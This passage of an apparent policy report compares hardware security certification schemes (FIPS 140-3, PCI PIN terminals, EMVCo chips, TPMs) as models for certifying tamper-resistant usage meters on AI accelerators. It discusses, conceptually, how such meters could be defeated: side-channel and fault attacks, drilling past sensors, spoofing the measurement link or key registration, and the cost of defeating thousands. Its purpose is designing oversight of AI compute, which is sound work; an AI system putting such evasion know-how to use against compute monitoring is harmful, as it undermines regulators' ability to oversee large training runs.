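| Certificates | Historical | Agencies may keep it in existing systems if they accept the risk |
| Certificates | Revoked | The validation is no longer valid, and nobody may cite it as proof of compliance |

Vendors do not have to appear on the first two lists, and NIST's *Modules In Process* states that being listed does not guarantee validation. A meter vendor that advertised its product as "under test" would show only that it had hired a laboratory and given it the module. Entries on the testing list disappear after 18 months. The review list gives the date of the latest change, so a reader can see where a module has stalled. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for an Intel networking module records at least 341 days on that list.

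A certificate can become Historical without anybody finding a flaw in the module. Its five-year term may have ended, the government may have withdrawn approval from one of the module's algorithms, or the module may depend on another whose certificate is Historical. Revocation is more serious and usually follows the discovery of a security flaw or of false information in the submission. When somebody reports a flaw, the two agencies and the laboratory investigate. The agencies can then revoke the certificate, add a warning to it or leave it unchanged.

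After 21 September 2026, the remaining certificates under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, moved to the Historical list. One of them belonged to the IBM 4769, a security card for servers that had reached Level 4, the highest level. NIST's *Certificate #4079* gives "sunsetting" as the reason. The card's successor, the 4770, also met Level 4 under the old standard, according to its security policy (IBM (2023)), and in November 2026 two versions of it were in Review for FIPS 140-3. A regulator that required Active certificates for usage meters would need a rule for chips already in use when a standard is retired.

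### Four levels of physical protection

ISO/IEC 19790 divides its requirements into eleven areas, including interfaces, authentication, self-tests and physical security. Each area that applies to a module receives its own level, and the lowest becomes the module's overall level. Apple, for example, has submitted a hardware key store at Level 2 overall but Level 3 for physical security. The cryptographic algorithms are the same at every level, so the physical security level is the relevant one when an attacker has the device.

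| Level | Physical protection | What it would mean for the usage meter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade parts | The owner could open the meter and probe it, and nobody would know |
| 2 | Also tamper evidence, such as seals or an opaque coating that shows damage | The owner could open it, but a visiting inspector might notice |
| 3 | Also a hard coating or strong enclosure. Any covers must trigger erasure of the keys when opened. The module must detect abnormal voltage and temperature or pass tests under them | The owner would probably destroy some samples while learning how to get in |
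| 4 | Also a complete envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys, with active protection against abnormal voltage and temperature | The owner would have to defeat the sensors before they reacted |

IBM's 4758 card shows the difference between Levels 3 and 4. It was the first product to reach Level 4, under the original FIPS 140-1. Tech Monitor reported IBM's claim that the card erased its secrets when it detected penetration, radiation, abnormal voltage or extreme temperatures. A conductive mesh surrounded the electronics, so a drill would break the circuit wherever it entered. Another version relied mainly on a contact under the cover, which would detect someone lifting the cover but might miss a drill coming through the side. Cryptsoft's *Certificate 117* puts that version at Level 3 overall, although several other areas of its design met Level 4.

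### A hardware security module at Level 3

Entrust's nShield 5s is a hardware security module (HSM), a dedicated device that stores keys and uses them inside a protected enclosure. It is a card that plugs into a server, and companies use it for tasks such as signing software and running identity systems. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) lists it at Level 3 overall.

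Hard, opaque epoxy resin covers the electronics on both sides of the circuit board. The heat sink and the outer edge of the resin mark the module's boundary. Sensors shut the card down if its temperature falls to 2°C or rises to 95°C, or if its supply voltage falls to 8 volts or rises to 14.5 volts. The policy also gives 0°C to 95°C as the range for testing the enclosure's hardness, which matters because an attacker might try to soften the resin with heat or make it brittle with cold.

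Entrust also sells the card inside larger network appliances. The cryptographic boundary stays around the card, so the validation does not cover the rest of the appliance.

The only method the security policy lists for erasing keys is a factory reset, which an operator has to start. Level 3 does not require automatic erasure here because that rule applies to doors and removable covers, and a solid block of resin has neither. The card can also sign a statement about its own configuration, much as the usage meter would sign its reports. The policy says the card's key for signing these statements is stored unencrypted in flash memory, so an attacker who got through the resin without damaging the memory might be able to read it.

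Entrust tells customers to inspect the resin every month for damage. The owner of a usage meter would be looking for evidence of their own tampering, so a regulator's inspectors would have to check the resin instead, and someone would have to record which chips they had checked.

The factory reset raises a similar problem. FIPS 140-3 assumes that a "crypto officer" sets up and manages the module, and for an HSM that person normally works for the customer. If the meter's vendor gave the same powers to the data centre, the data centre might be able to wipe the count whenever it liked, so the regulator would have to be the crypto officer.

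Level 4 would address some of these weaknesses, but its sensors have to keep working while the chip is unplugged, which normally requires a battery, and a mesh around a whole accelerator would have to let out far more heat than an HSM produces. Erasing keys is also less effective in a meter than in a bank's HSM. A thief who opens the HSM finds no keys, so the bank is safe. An accelerator whose meter has erased its keys can no longer sign reports, but its compute units may still work. The designer would have to make those units stop whenever they lost contact with the meter, which no FIPS level requires.

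### Side channels and faults

FIPS 140-3 has a separate area for "non-invasive" or side-channel attacks, such as inferring the signing key from the meter's power consumption. ISO/IEC 17825 (ISO, 2024) contains a test for Levels 3 and 4. NIST has been slow to settle on its own rules, and in January 2025 it was still working on the draft in *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (Schaffer, 2021).

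Saarinen explains that the ISO test builds on Test Vector Leakage Assessment. In the usual form of this method, the laboratory records the device's power consumption while the device processes one fixed input many times and many random inputs. If the two sets of recordings differ by more than chance would explain, the device is leaking information about the data it handles. The method is good at finding leaks, but it does not show whether anyone could use a particular leak to recover a key. A Common Criteria evaluator would try to recover the key, and would score the attack if it worked.

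For now, a module can reach Level 3 without any side-channel test. Entrust marks both non-invasive security and "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable to the nShield. The second area lets a vendor claim defences that the rest of the standard does not cover. The IBM 4769's Level 4 certificate also had an exception for mitigation of other attacks. A regulator relying on FIPS for the usage meter would have to ask for side-channel testing separately.

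Fault attacks make a chip miscalculate, often by disturbing its voltage. At Level 3, the vendor must either build in protection against abnormal voltage and temperature or have the module tested under those conditions. The nShield has built-in protection, but its published limits do not show whether the sensors would catch a voltage drop lasting a few billionths of a second. Only Level 4 requires specific protection against fault attacks.

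### The 2025 edition of the requirements

ISO replaced the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790 in February 2025, but NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Standards*, updated that November, still refers to the 2012 edition and to test methods from 2017. A vendor preparing a usage meter would therefore have to design for the old requirements while tracking the new ones.

The new edition includes the ISO side-channel test in its annex on non-invasive attacks, and has another annex on secure development, manufacturing and operation. It also introduces attestation, an optional service that records the module's firmware, settings and internal registers. atsec's *Highlights from ICMC 2025* (2025), a testing laboratory's report from an industry conference, describes a session on parts of the new edition that still need interpretation.

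The usage meter's count would fit in such a record as a register value. If NIST adopts the new edition, a laboratory could check that the record came from the meter and gave the register's value correctly, but not that the count itself was accurate.

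## How payment terminals and cards are certified to resist tampering

Payments are the best example of an industry that has certified tamper-responsive hardware and deployed it in very large numbers. A card payment terminal erases its keys when somebody breaks into it. FIPS 140-3 requires a device to detect drilling from any direction only at Level 4, which few products reach. Yet shops and restaurants worldwide keep terminals with tamper sensors on open counters, and a typical one costs a few hundred dollars.

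The PCI Security Standards Council (PCI SSC) approves terminals that accept PINs under its PIN Transaction Security (PTS) programme, and EMVCo evaluates the chips in payment cards and phones. Card companies control both organisations. PCI SSC's *PCI PIN Transaction Security Device Testing and Approval Program Guide* (2020) lists the council's members as American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa.

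### What a terminal has to withstand

PCI SSC published the current terminal requirements, version 7.0, in May 2025. *Just Published* (Malone, 2025) counts 59 changes from the previous version. The details below come from version 6.1, *Payment Card Industry PTS POI Modular Security Requirements* (PCI SSC, 2022). Approvals under version 6 remain valid until 2032.

A terminal that detects tampering must immediately stop working and erase its sensitive data. It has to react to drills, lasers and chemical solvents, and to anyone who opens a cover, splits the casing along its seams or reaches in through a vent. Designers usually combine switches with a conductive mesh like the one in IBM's card, and keep the keys in battery-powered memory. When a sensor trips, a circuit wipes the memory. A flat battery also erases it, and the terminal then needs new keys before it can take another PIN.

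The terminal must also test its own integrity at least once a day, reject firmware that the vendor has not signed, and contain no hidden functions. A foreign government would also want the usage meter to have no hidden functions, although this is hard to test.

PCI SSC accepts that almost any physical barrier will fail if an attacker has enough time. It therefore sets minimum levels of attack difficulty, measured in points, much as Common Criteria does. The points come from PCI SSC's own tables, so a PCI score of 26 is not equivalent to a 26 under ENISA's method.

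| What the attacker is trying to do | Minimum total | Minimum for carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Break in and extract a key that protects PINs | 35 | 15 |
| Disable the sensors and plant a bug that records PINs | 26 | 13 |
| Work out a PIN from sounds, radio emissions or power use | 26 | 13 |
| Break in and extract a key that protects card account data | 26 | 13 |
| Tamper with the chip-card reader in an ordinary terminal | 20 | 10 |
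| Alter the screen prompts so that customers type a PIN when the terminal is not encrypting | 18 | 9 |
| Get at account data from a magnetic stripe or contactless card | 16 | 8 |

The right-hand column is the most useful part for a regulator. ENISA's combined score can give a High rating to a product that is easy to defeat once instructions for the attack are available. That product would fail if there were a separate minimum score for carrying out the attack, however hard the attack had been to discover. The usage meter's certifier could adopt this rule without using PCI SSC's numbers.

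PIN keys have the highest minimum, presumably because anyone who has one can decrypt PINs from intercepted messages without leaving a bug in the terminal. The meter's signing key should have a similarly high minimum.

The rules require a terminal to protect PINs from eavesdropping equipment even if the sales clerk is helping the attacker. They also rely on customers to spot tampering. The card slot must be in full view so that the person inserting a card can notice a wire coming out of it. A data centre lacks this check because it has no regular visitors who would lose money if the owner tampered with a meter.

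One change in version 7.0 would be risky to copy. Malone reports that this version now allows some keys to survive tampering, provided that the terminal uses forward secrecy and that extracting a key requires destroying the processing element that uses it. Forward secrecy means that somebody who obtains a key still cannot decrypt earlier messages. This makes sense for a terminal, where the main concern is PINs that customers have already typed. But the owner of a usage meter would want the key to sign false reports in future, and might be willing to destroy the meter's processor to get it.

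### From the laboratory to the approved list

The vendor hires one of the laboratories that PCI SSC recognises, pays it directly, and answers "yes" or "not applicable" to every requirement. PCI SSC does not accept reports containing a "no" and grants no partial approvals. The laboratory may point out likely failures before formal testing starts, but it may not advise on the design. If the vendor has to change the hardware or firmware to fix a fault, the terminal goes through testing again at the vendor's expense.

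PCI SSC then has 14 days to raise questions about the report, and another seven days each time the laboratory sends a satisfactory answer. NIST, by comparison, allows up to 24 months for its review of a cryptographic module. But PCI SSC bases its decision solely on the laboratory's report, so a reviewer can query a test that looks weak but is unlikely to discover an attack that the laboratory never considered.

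PCI SSC also receives and stores two working terminals for each new approval. It can use them to test attack techniques that were unknown at the time of the evaluation, or to investigate a model that criminals have compromised. A regulator could likewise keep specimens of the usage meter, which inspectors could also compare with chips taken from a data centre.

Approval covers only terminals identical to the ones the laboratory tested. Buyers check the hardware and firmware numbers against the public list, where an "x" marks a character that may vary, for instance to show the colour or country, but security features may not vary. Every January the vendor must confirm that any firmware changes followed the rules. It must also report any security breach within 24 hours, after which PCI SSC can investigate, warn customers and withdraw the approval.

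Vendors can also build terminals from approved parts. A ticket machine, for example, may contain a PIN pad from one company and a card reader from another. The laboratory does not have to repeat all the tests on the parts, but it must check that combining them has not created a new way to reach the account data. The machine's approval expires when its oldest part's approval does. A similar integration test could cover the usage meter's link to the compute units.

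### How old designs leave the market

Each Common Criteria certificate has its own expiry date, but PCI SSC gives nearly all terminals approved under the same major version of its standard the same expiry date, regardless of when the laboratory tested them. That date is normally six years after the next version takes effect. During a 12-month overlap, vendors can submit new designs under either version.

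PCI SSC has repeatedly postponed these deadlines. VikingCloud, a compliance company, says that Visa and PCI SSC both delayed their deadlines for version 3 terminals by a year because of the pandemic. Version 5 approvals were due to end in April 2026, but PCI SSC's *Extension of Expiration of PCI PTS POI v5 Devices* (2025) moved the date to April 2027, citing shortages of technicians and hardware. PCI SSC acknowledged that older terminals may be less resistant to some new attacks, but did not expect a material increase in risk. The 2020 guide gave version 6 an expiry date of April 2030, but PCI SSC's *Extension of Expiration of the PCI PTS POI v6 Security Requirements* (2025) put it at April 2032 and let vendors seek new approvals under that version until the end of June 2026.

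The expiry of a terminal's approval mainly affects sales. NCR Voyix's *Voyix Connect (formerly Connected Payments) Payment Hardware End of Sale & Support* (2025) says customers cannot buy or deploy expired models, except to repair or replace terminals of the same type, but terminals already deployed may stay in place. Each card company makes the final decision, according to PCI SSC's *What are the expiry dates for PTS POI device approvals?* Some countries are stricter. New Zealand, where Payments NZ sets the rules for terminals, retires old versions sooner than other markets do.

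Firmware approval expires sooner than hardware approval. Since version 6, it has expired about every three years unless a laboratory re-examines the firmware and checks matters such as remote access, the separation of applications and how the vendor handles vulnerabilities. These checks may do more for security than replacing the casing. Grant Thornton's *PTS POI Security Requirement Change Analysis* (2025), commissioned by Payments NZ, found that the physical requirements had barely changed between versions 3 and 6. Most of the new requirements concerned firmware and the supply chain.

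A regulator could not adopt this timetable unchanged. Terminal approvals last about 10 to 12 years, according to terminal maker Ingenico's *How PCI PTS v7 Will Impact Merchants and Payment Providers* (2026), while O'Gara and colleagues expect an accelerator to be useful for about three years. A weak meter would therefore be obsolete long before its approval expired. The regulator would need much shorter approvals, and could make expiry affect chips already in use by refusing to renew their licences. Ingenico reports that PCI SSC is considering smaller updates in response to events, so the payment industry may itself abandon its fixed schedule.

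### What surrounds the terminal

PTS approval covers a terminal only until it reaches the place where its first payment keys are loaded or where it goes into service. After that, the acquirer (the financial institution that handles the shop's card payments) and its agents are responsible for it.

A secure site called a key injection facility usually loads the keys into new terminals. According to the testing company UL (2021), these facilities must manage keys under a separate standard, PCI PIN. Every terminal must have its own secret keys, and knowing one terminal's key must not help anyone work out another's. SECURITM's *PIN Security Requirements*, which reproduces the standard, adds that only the terminal and a minimum number of facilities may hold each key.

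A payment terminal and the acquirer's equipment generally need the same secret key, so somebody has to deliver it. A usage meter could avoid this by generating its private key internally and releasing only the public key, so that no facility would ever hold the secret. But somebody would still have to record which public key belonged to which chip. A corrupt employee could register an ordinary computer's key as a genuine meter's, and every false report signed with that key would pass the regulator's checks. The certificate would therefore have to cover the registration process as well as the chip.

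Once terminals are in shops, acquirers must keep records showing that the terminals are approved models. Merchants are responsible for listing their terminals and inspecting them for signs of tampering or substitution. PCI SSC discourages plastic covers over keypads partly because a cover could hide a tap or evidence of damage during these inspections (PCI SSC, *PCI PTS POI Evaluation FAQs*, 2020).

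Banks also look for fraud in the payments themselves. If hundreds of customers report stolen money and all of them recently used the same petrol station, investigators know to check its terminal, even if it shows no damage. This monitoring catches some of the failures that certification misses and limits how long a criminal can profit from one compromised terminal. Such failures do occur, and in 2008 Cambridge researchers tapped PIN pads that had been approved. PCI SSC designed its requirements with monitoring in mind, weighing the benefit of each requirement against its cost. It doesn't aim to eliminate fraud, only to make it less likely and limit the damage.

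### Certifying the chip in a card

Banks have issued billions of chip cards based on far fewer designs. By May 2025, EMVCo (2025) had evaluated more than 900 card products and 190 mobile products and issued over 2,300 security certificates. It relied on 14 independent laboratories.

EMVCo uses composite evaluation, in which evaluators first examine the chip and its built-in cryptographic code, then the platform (the chip with an operating system), and finally the complete card with its payment applications. Keysight, which sells these evaluations, says many chip makers use a Common Criteria certificate for the first stage, because governments want the same chips for other purposes and EMVCo recognises the results.

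The laboratory's report on a chip or platform must include a vulnerability analysis and penetration tests, in which evaluators try to break the product. EMVCo reviews the report and asks the laboratory for more work if it is not satisfied, according to its *Chip & Platform Approval Process*. When it gained accreditation as a certification body, EMVCo (2024) stated that a product must reach a "High" level of resistance under the European smart-card scoring method where the requirements call for it. This standard is demanding for a payment card, because banks mail cards to millions of people and any of them can take one apart at home.

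EMVCo regularly reviews products against the latest threats before extending their certificates, and in one chip's certificate it reserves the right to run new or random tests throughout the product's lifetime. A chip whose design hasn't changed can therefore lose its certificate if attackers get better. The usage meter would also need repeated review and testing. Banks have an advantage, though, because they replace cards every few years anyway and can cancel one remotely at any time.

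EMVCo adds a chip or platform to its public lists only if the vendor asks. This causes little trouble in payments, where banks and card makers can ask the chip's supplier for its certificate number. A foreign government assessing a usage meter on an AI chip would have no business relationship with the vendor, so listing would have to be compulsory.

### Why vendors and merchants go along with it

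In most certification schemes the relying party has little influence over the product, but the card companies set the requirements for payment terminals and also run the networks that terminals connect to. PCI SSC leaves enforcement to them, and a vendor without an approval has almost nobody to sell to. The card companies can also act on their own. Visa announced in 2018 that it would stop accepting version 3 terminals for new deployments after April 2020, and PCI SSC later adopted the same date.

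The card companies can also decide who pays for fraud. In October 2015 they changed their US rules so that a shop without a chip reader generally bore the loss if someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card there. Before that, the bank that issued the card had usually paid. A merchant could buy a new terminal or keep its old one and accept the risk. The rule concerned the use of chips rather than tamper resistance, but it shows how a network can put pressure on millions of merchants without inspecting any of them.

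Vendors in turn pass the financial risk of expired approvals on to their customers. Verifone, another terminal maker, warned customers that, subject to their contracts, it would accept no liability for version 5 terminals they kept using after the approvals expired. Anyone planning to deploy large numbers of expired terminals would have to discuss liability with their supplier.

All this depends on measurable losses. When a thief uses a stolen PIN, the loss is a sum of money that a contract can assign to a bank, a shop or a vendor. If a usage meter on an AI chip undercounts, the harm falls on the public or on a rival state, and may never appear in anybody's accounts.

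### Comparing terminals with accelerators

Spending $100 on sensors and a battery would add a third to the cost of a $300 terminal but only about 0.3 per cent to that of a $30,000 accelerator, so the designer of a usage meter for accelerators can afford better protection than the designer of a terminal. False alarms do more harm on an accelerator, however. A shop whose terminal wipes its keys by mistake can plug in a spare, while a data centre might lose the use of an expensive chip until somebody authorised could restore its keys, and might have to interrupt a training run.

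The rewards for an attacker also differ. A criminal who bugs a terminal can collect card details only until the bank notices, and still has to turn them into cash, while the owner of an accelerator can keep using it after defeating its meter. If defeating each meter costs $3,000 once the method is known, doing so on 10,000 chips worth $30,000 each would cost $30 million, a tenth of the price of the hardware. One defeated meter would hardly matter to a regulator concerned with the largest training runs, so certification should focus on the cost of defeating thousands. This is another reason to set a separate minimum for repeating an attack.

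Heat makes it hard to use a payment terminal's design for AI chips. A terminal uses little power and can sit in a nearly sealed case, whereas Nvidia's H100 can draw up to 700 watts. PCI SSC treats even a ventilation opening as a possible entry point for an attacker. Sealing only the meter would avoid the heat problem but leave the link between the meter and the compute units exposed.

A greater difficulty is that the AI chip's owner wants the attack to succeed. Most merchants, by contrast, gain little from a bugged terminal and could lose the ability to take cards. PCI SSC can approve some hardware security modules on the condition that customers keep them in a controlled environment, because the customers want to protect their own keys. In a data centre, the owner controls the locks and guards, so the meter would have to qualify for use anywhere, without relying on the building's security.

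AI chips also have no equivalent of the card network. A payment terminal is of little use unless a bank accepts its transactions, but an accelerator can run computations without anyone's approval. Licence renewal is the closest substitute, and it works only while the meter does. Nvidia owns its monitoring tool, which depends on what the chips report. Cardholders notice missing money, but an unreported training run has no comparable victim, so a broken meter might go undetected for the whole life of the chip.

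A regulator could replace some of these pressures. It could require the operator to pay a deposit on each chip and forfeit it if inspectors found tampering, and it could suspend exports of any chip model whose meter had failed. Inspectors could also compare the meters' reports with the data centre's electricity consumption, as a crude form of fraud monitoring. But unlike Visa's refusal of a terminal, these measures require inspectors with access to the data centre and a government willing to stop sales of a profitable product.

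## The Trusted Platform Module as a certified security chip in ordinary computers

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a small security processor, or equivalent firmware, that holds keys and records what software a computer has started. Nearly every new PC has one. Of the certified devices, it is probably the most similar to the usage meter, because it sits beside a much larger processor and signs reports about that processor. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium that AMD, HP, IBM, Intel and Microsoft founded in 2003, writes the specification.

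### What a TPM does when a computer starts

The first step is measurement. When the computer starts, the processor first runs a short piece of firmware that serves as the root of trust. This firmware computes a hash of the next piece of software, sends the hash to the TPM and then starts that software, which does the same for the next. Ruiloba Portilla notes that the chain can continue past the firmware into the operating system and applications.

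The TPM stores these hashes in platform configuration registers. Software cannot write a value of its choice into a register and can only "extend" it. The TPM joins the new hash to the register's current value, hashes the two together and keeps the result:

new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

Suppose the register starts at zero and the computer measures its firmware and then a malicious boot loader. The computer records the boot loader's hash in the register before the boot loader runs. To hide it, the attacker would have to find a further measurement that set the register to the value a legitimate boot loader would have produced, and a good hash function makes that infeasible. The main start-up registers return to zero only when the computer restarts.

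In the next step, reporting, an outsider sends the TPM a random number, and the TPM signs it together with the register values. The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report. The computer also sends a log of everything it measured, and the outsider repeats the hashing to check that the log produces the signed values. The outsider must also know which measurements are acceptable. This is difficult for PCs, which have many combinations of firmware and settings, but it would be easy for a usage meter with two or three approved firmware versions.

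The signature is of little use to the outsider without evidence that the key belongs to a real TPM. Each TPM therefore has an endorsement key, and its maker can issue a certificate stating that the key belongs to a genuine TPM. A second certificate can tie the TPM to a particular computer. A usage meter would need both certificates, because a genuine meter moved to an idle accelerator would report an accurate count for the wrong chip.

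The last function is sealing, in which the TPM encrypts a secret and releases it only if the registers hold approved values. Windows can use this to protect the key to an encrypted disk. If a thief starts a stolen laptop from a USB stick, the register values do not match the approved ones, and the disk stays locked.

### What the usage meter would need to add

| Function | TPM | Usage meter |
|---|---|---|
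| Measuring | Software sends hashes to the TPM | The compute units would have to send a count through a link that software cannot alter |
| Storing | Registers return to zero at each restart | The count must survive restarts |
| Reporting | The TPM signs the register values | The meter would sign the count in much the same way |
| Acting on the result | The TPM withholds a secret | The meter must slow down or stop a chip that is already running |

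The biggest difference is in the last row. The Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025) describes the TPM as "a passive device controlled by the software running on the computer system". It records the values that software sends and cannot stop the processor. The TPM can prevent a computer from starting properly by withholding a key, but it cannot take back a key it has released, so the expiry of a licence during a training run would have no effect.

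The first piece of measuring code is also outside the TPM. If an attacker replaces it with code that sends the hashes of approved software while running something else, the TPM will sign a false record. The usage meter has the same weakness at its link to the compute units.

TPMs have counters that survive a power cut, and their design offers an alternative to a capacitor for dealing with an owner who cuts the power just before the meter's hourly save. The TPM 2.0 specification allows a counter to be kept in fast memory and copied to permanent memory only at intervals. After an unexpected loss of power, the TPM sets the counter to the highest value it could have reached. A meter that did this would count the whole hour as used, so the owner would gain nothing by cutting the power. But an honest data centre would lose up to an hour of licensed time per chip in each outage.

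The TPM's clock is less useful, because it runs only while the TPM has power. The TPM's signed reports include the number of restarts and a warning if the clock may have gone backwards. A regulator could use similar fields to identify accelerators that lose power suspiciously often, but the meter would still need a clock that keeps running when the chip is off.

### How TPMs are certified

The Trusted Computing Group announced its certification programme in April 2009. A maker has to pass two sets of checks on different questions.

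Compliance testing checks whether the TPM follows the specification. Makers run the Trusted Computing Group's automated tests themselves. The group reviews the results but does not check that the maker really ran the tests on the product. This is tolerable for PCs, because a TPM that breaks the specification will soon cause problems with Windows or Linux. It would work poorly for the usage meter, because no customer would complain about a meter that counted too little.

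The maker must have the chip independently evaluated and obtain a Common Criteria certificate against the consortium's protection profile. The profile's requirements have become stricter since the first drafts. In 2001 the consortium's predecessor, the Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, was working at EAL3 with some additions, according to the revision history in *TCPA TPM PP Version 1.9.7*. The profile for TPM 1.2 required EAL4 and AVA_VAN.4 by the time it was certified (BSI, 2008).

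The current profile, published in December 2025, keeps those two levels and adds requirements on development-site security and on handling flaws. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified it in April 2026 for five years, according to ENISA's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2026). At those levels, a TPM could be certified even if it were vulnerable to the hypothetical key extraction that scored 26 points against the usage meter.

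The profile requires "strict" conformance, which means a product must meet every requirement but its maker can promise more. *Trusted Platform Module ST33TPHF2XSPI TPM Firmware 1.771 ST33TPHF2XI2C TPM Firmware 2.771* (Collart, 2026), the security target for an STMicroelectronics chip, claims AVA_VAN.5 and adds two threats, forged updates and attempts to reinstall an older, vulnerable version of the firmware. Exact conformance would normally have ruled out such additions. A meter's profile could likewise set a minimum that makers are free to exceed.

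The same document shows how much a certified chip's security can depend on the manufacturing process. STMicroelectronics generates the TPM's endorsement keys in a hardware security module outside the chip, stores them in encrypted form on a server, and writes them to the chips at secure sites in France and Singapore. Collart includes these steps in the evaluated life cycle, so the laboratory has to consider them. This may be good enough for a PC, but a government that distrusted the meter's maker would insist on keys generated inside the chip.

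Updates are another difficulty, because the Trusted Computing Group allows a maker to replace the firmware on a certified TPM with an uncertified version, provided the user can find out. With a usage meter, the regulator rather than the user needs to know, and it could refuse to license chips whose reports showed uncertified firmware.

Many manufacturers also seek FIPS validation for the same chips, mainly to sell to the US government. Under FIPS 140-2, discrete TPM chips from Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics reached Level 2 overall and Level 3 for physical security. FIPS covers the cryptography and the enclosure, while the Common Criteria profile also covers how the TPM extends its registers and reports their values. Neither certificate covers the code on the computer that takes the measurements.

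By December 2026 the Trusted Computing Group listed 85 certified TPM products, but only ten certified network products and one certified storage device. The consortium's name was evidently not enough to make certification common. Very large buyers pushed for certification of TPMs, but not of the other products.

### How TPMs spread

The first TPMs reached the market in 2003 and followed version 1.1b of the specification. Few people used them, and many computers shipped with the TPM turned off. In 2007 the US Defense Department told its purchasers to choose new computers with a TPM of version 1.2 or later where one was available, which helped make TPMs standard in business laptops. The certification programme began two years later, so the rule created demand for TPMs but not specifically for certified ones.

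When it launched the programme, the Trusted Computing Group (2009) said that millions of PCs, servers and embedded systems used TPMs. ISO adopted version 1.2 of the TPM specification as an international standard in 2009 and version 2.0 in 2015.

Microsoft did the most to make TPMs universal. It planned to require TPM 2.0 in all certified Windows PCs from January 2015, but made it optional a month before the deadline. From July 2016, it required manufacturers to include TPM 2.0 in new models and switch it on. Windows 11, released in 2021, made TPM 2.0 a condition of running the operating system. That requirement came 18 years after the first chips, when most of the computers it applied to already had the hardware. Well over a billion devices now have TPMs.

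A regulator of AI chips could move faster, because a handful of companies design nearly all of them. However, it could not count on a software company with Microsoft's leverage. PC makers accepted the TPM because they wanted to sell Windows machines, and no single piece of software is as important to selling accelerators, except perhaps Nvidia's own.

Requirements are changing again as the industry prepares for quantum computers, which could break the signatures TPMs now use. In August 2026 the Trusted Computing Group published guidance to help buyers check makers' claims of quantum safety, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims*. The guidance defines a "PQC-ready" TPM as one that already supports post-quantum cryptography and a "PQC-upgradable" TPM as one that could support it after an update. Help Net Security's *New TCG guidance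 gives buyers a way to test PQC-ready TPM claims* reports that certification for PQC-ready TPMs was still only planned. A buyer could therefore easily mistake the "PQC-ready" label for a certification.

### Separate chips and firmware TPMs

A separate TPM is a chip soldered to the motherboard, with its own processor and memory. Its designer can surround the circuits with shields and sensors. A firmware TPM is a program that runs in a protected area of the computer's main processor. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm provide firmware TPMs, which add almost nothing to the cost of a computer. That low cost is largely why TPMs could become universal.

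Each design has a physical weakness. A separate TPM communicates with the processor over wires on the motherboard, and in 2021 a security company called the Dolos Group read a disk-encryption key from those wires without attacking the TPM itself. A firmware TPM has no such wires to tap, but it shares a large, complicated chip with other functions, and most of that chip was not designed to resist tampering. Sharing the chip can also affect performance. In 2022 AMD acknowledged that its firmware TPM could make computers stutter, and manufacturers had to distribute a fix. Similar interruptions from a meter built into an accelerator could slow a whole training run.

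The consortium's certification suits separate TPM chips much better than TPMs built into processors. The profile describes a TPM as typically a single chip and requires it to resist physical probing. A laboratory can test this resistance on a small chip whose design hardly changes, but would find it much harder to test on a PC processor. The established certified chips come from Infineon, Nuvoton and STMicroelectronics. Intel, AMD and Qualcomm have official vendor identifiers for their TPMs, but these don't show that the TPMs are certified.

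Windows 11 accepts both kinds. A requirement that made TPMs nearly universal therefore did much less for certification, because a computer maker could satisfy it with firmware that no laboratory had evaluated against the profile. A regulator could repeat this mistake by requiring every accelerator to "have a usage meter". Chip designers would probably choose the cheapest version that met the rule, so the rule would have to demand a certificate and specify the attack strength. (Certificates are no guarantee either, as the ROCA and TPM-FAIL flaws in certified TPMs showed.)

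### The dispute over owner control

The technology was controversial before it was widely known. A TPM contains keys that the computer's owner cannot read, and it can use them to report to others what software the computer is running. Richard Stallman, who founded the free software movement, called this "treacherous computing". Ross Anderson, a security researcher at Cambridge, warned in 2002 that companies could use it to lock out competitors. For instance, a film studio might send films only to computers running an approved player, or a software company might stop rival programs from opening documents made with its software.

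The industry replied that the TPM was passive, so it could not block any program by itself, and that the owner could leave it switched off. To protect privacy, the consortium added a form of attestation that lets a TPM prove it is genuine without revealing which one it is. David Safford of IBM argued in 2002 that the chip was badly suited to copy protection because it was meant to stop remote software attacks, and an owner with physical access could extract its secrets.

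That was a sensible defence of the early TPM, but it would not work for the usage meter, which has to keep its secrets from that same person. Anonymous attestation would not help either, because the regulator needs to know which chip produced each count.

Seth Schoen of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, proposed a compromise called owner override, which would let an owner who was physically present make the computer attest to software it was not running. Owners would still learn if somebody else had altered their machines, but nobody could use attestation against them. The consortium did not adopt the idea, which would have made reports useless to anyone who distrusted the owner. Schoen's proposal helps distinguish mechanisms that serve the owner from those that check on the owner. It would do little harm to a TPM that protects a company's laptops but would defeat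 the purpose of a usage meter.

The worst predictions have not come true on PCs. By 2015 Stallman thought the TPMs then on sale were harmless because attempts to use them for copy protection had failed, though he later became more worried about TPM 2.0. Some online games now require a TPM to make cheating harder, which does treat the player as a possible cheater. Game companies can enforce this requirement because players need their servers, but nobody has similar leverage over the owner of an accelerator.

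Other critics complained that the TPM was too weak. The developers of TrueCrypt, a disk-encryption program, called it redundant because an attacker with administrator privileges or physical access could bypass it. They overstated the problem, since a TPM does stop some physical attacks, but their objection is a fair warning against assuming that a chip designed to protect its owner will also restrain that owner.

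Germany's experience shows that a security certificate can leave concerns about control of the computer unresolved. In 2013 BSI warned that using Windows 8 with TPM 2.0 meant a loss of control over the operating system and hardware, which worried it particularly in government and critical infrastructure. BSI later certified the first TPM 2.0 under Common Criteria, an Infineon chip, as Infosecurity Magazine's *German Federal Government Certifies Infineon TPM* reported. The certificate covered how well the chip protected its secrets, not BSI's earlier concern about who could use the chip to decide what a computer ran.

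### China's separate standard

In 1999 China issued rules that required government approval to import or sell foreign encryption products. The rules covered TPMs, so international PC makers commonly removed or disabled them in computers for the Chinese market. In 2007 China's cryptography regulator published a specification for a domestic alternative, the Trusted Cryptography Module (TCM), which Lenovo and other Chinese companies put in their computers.

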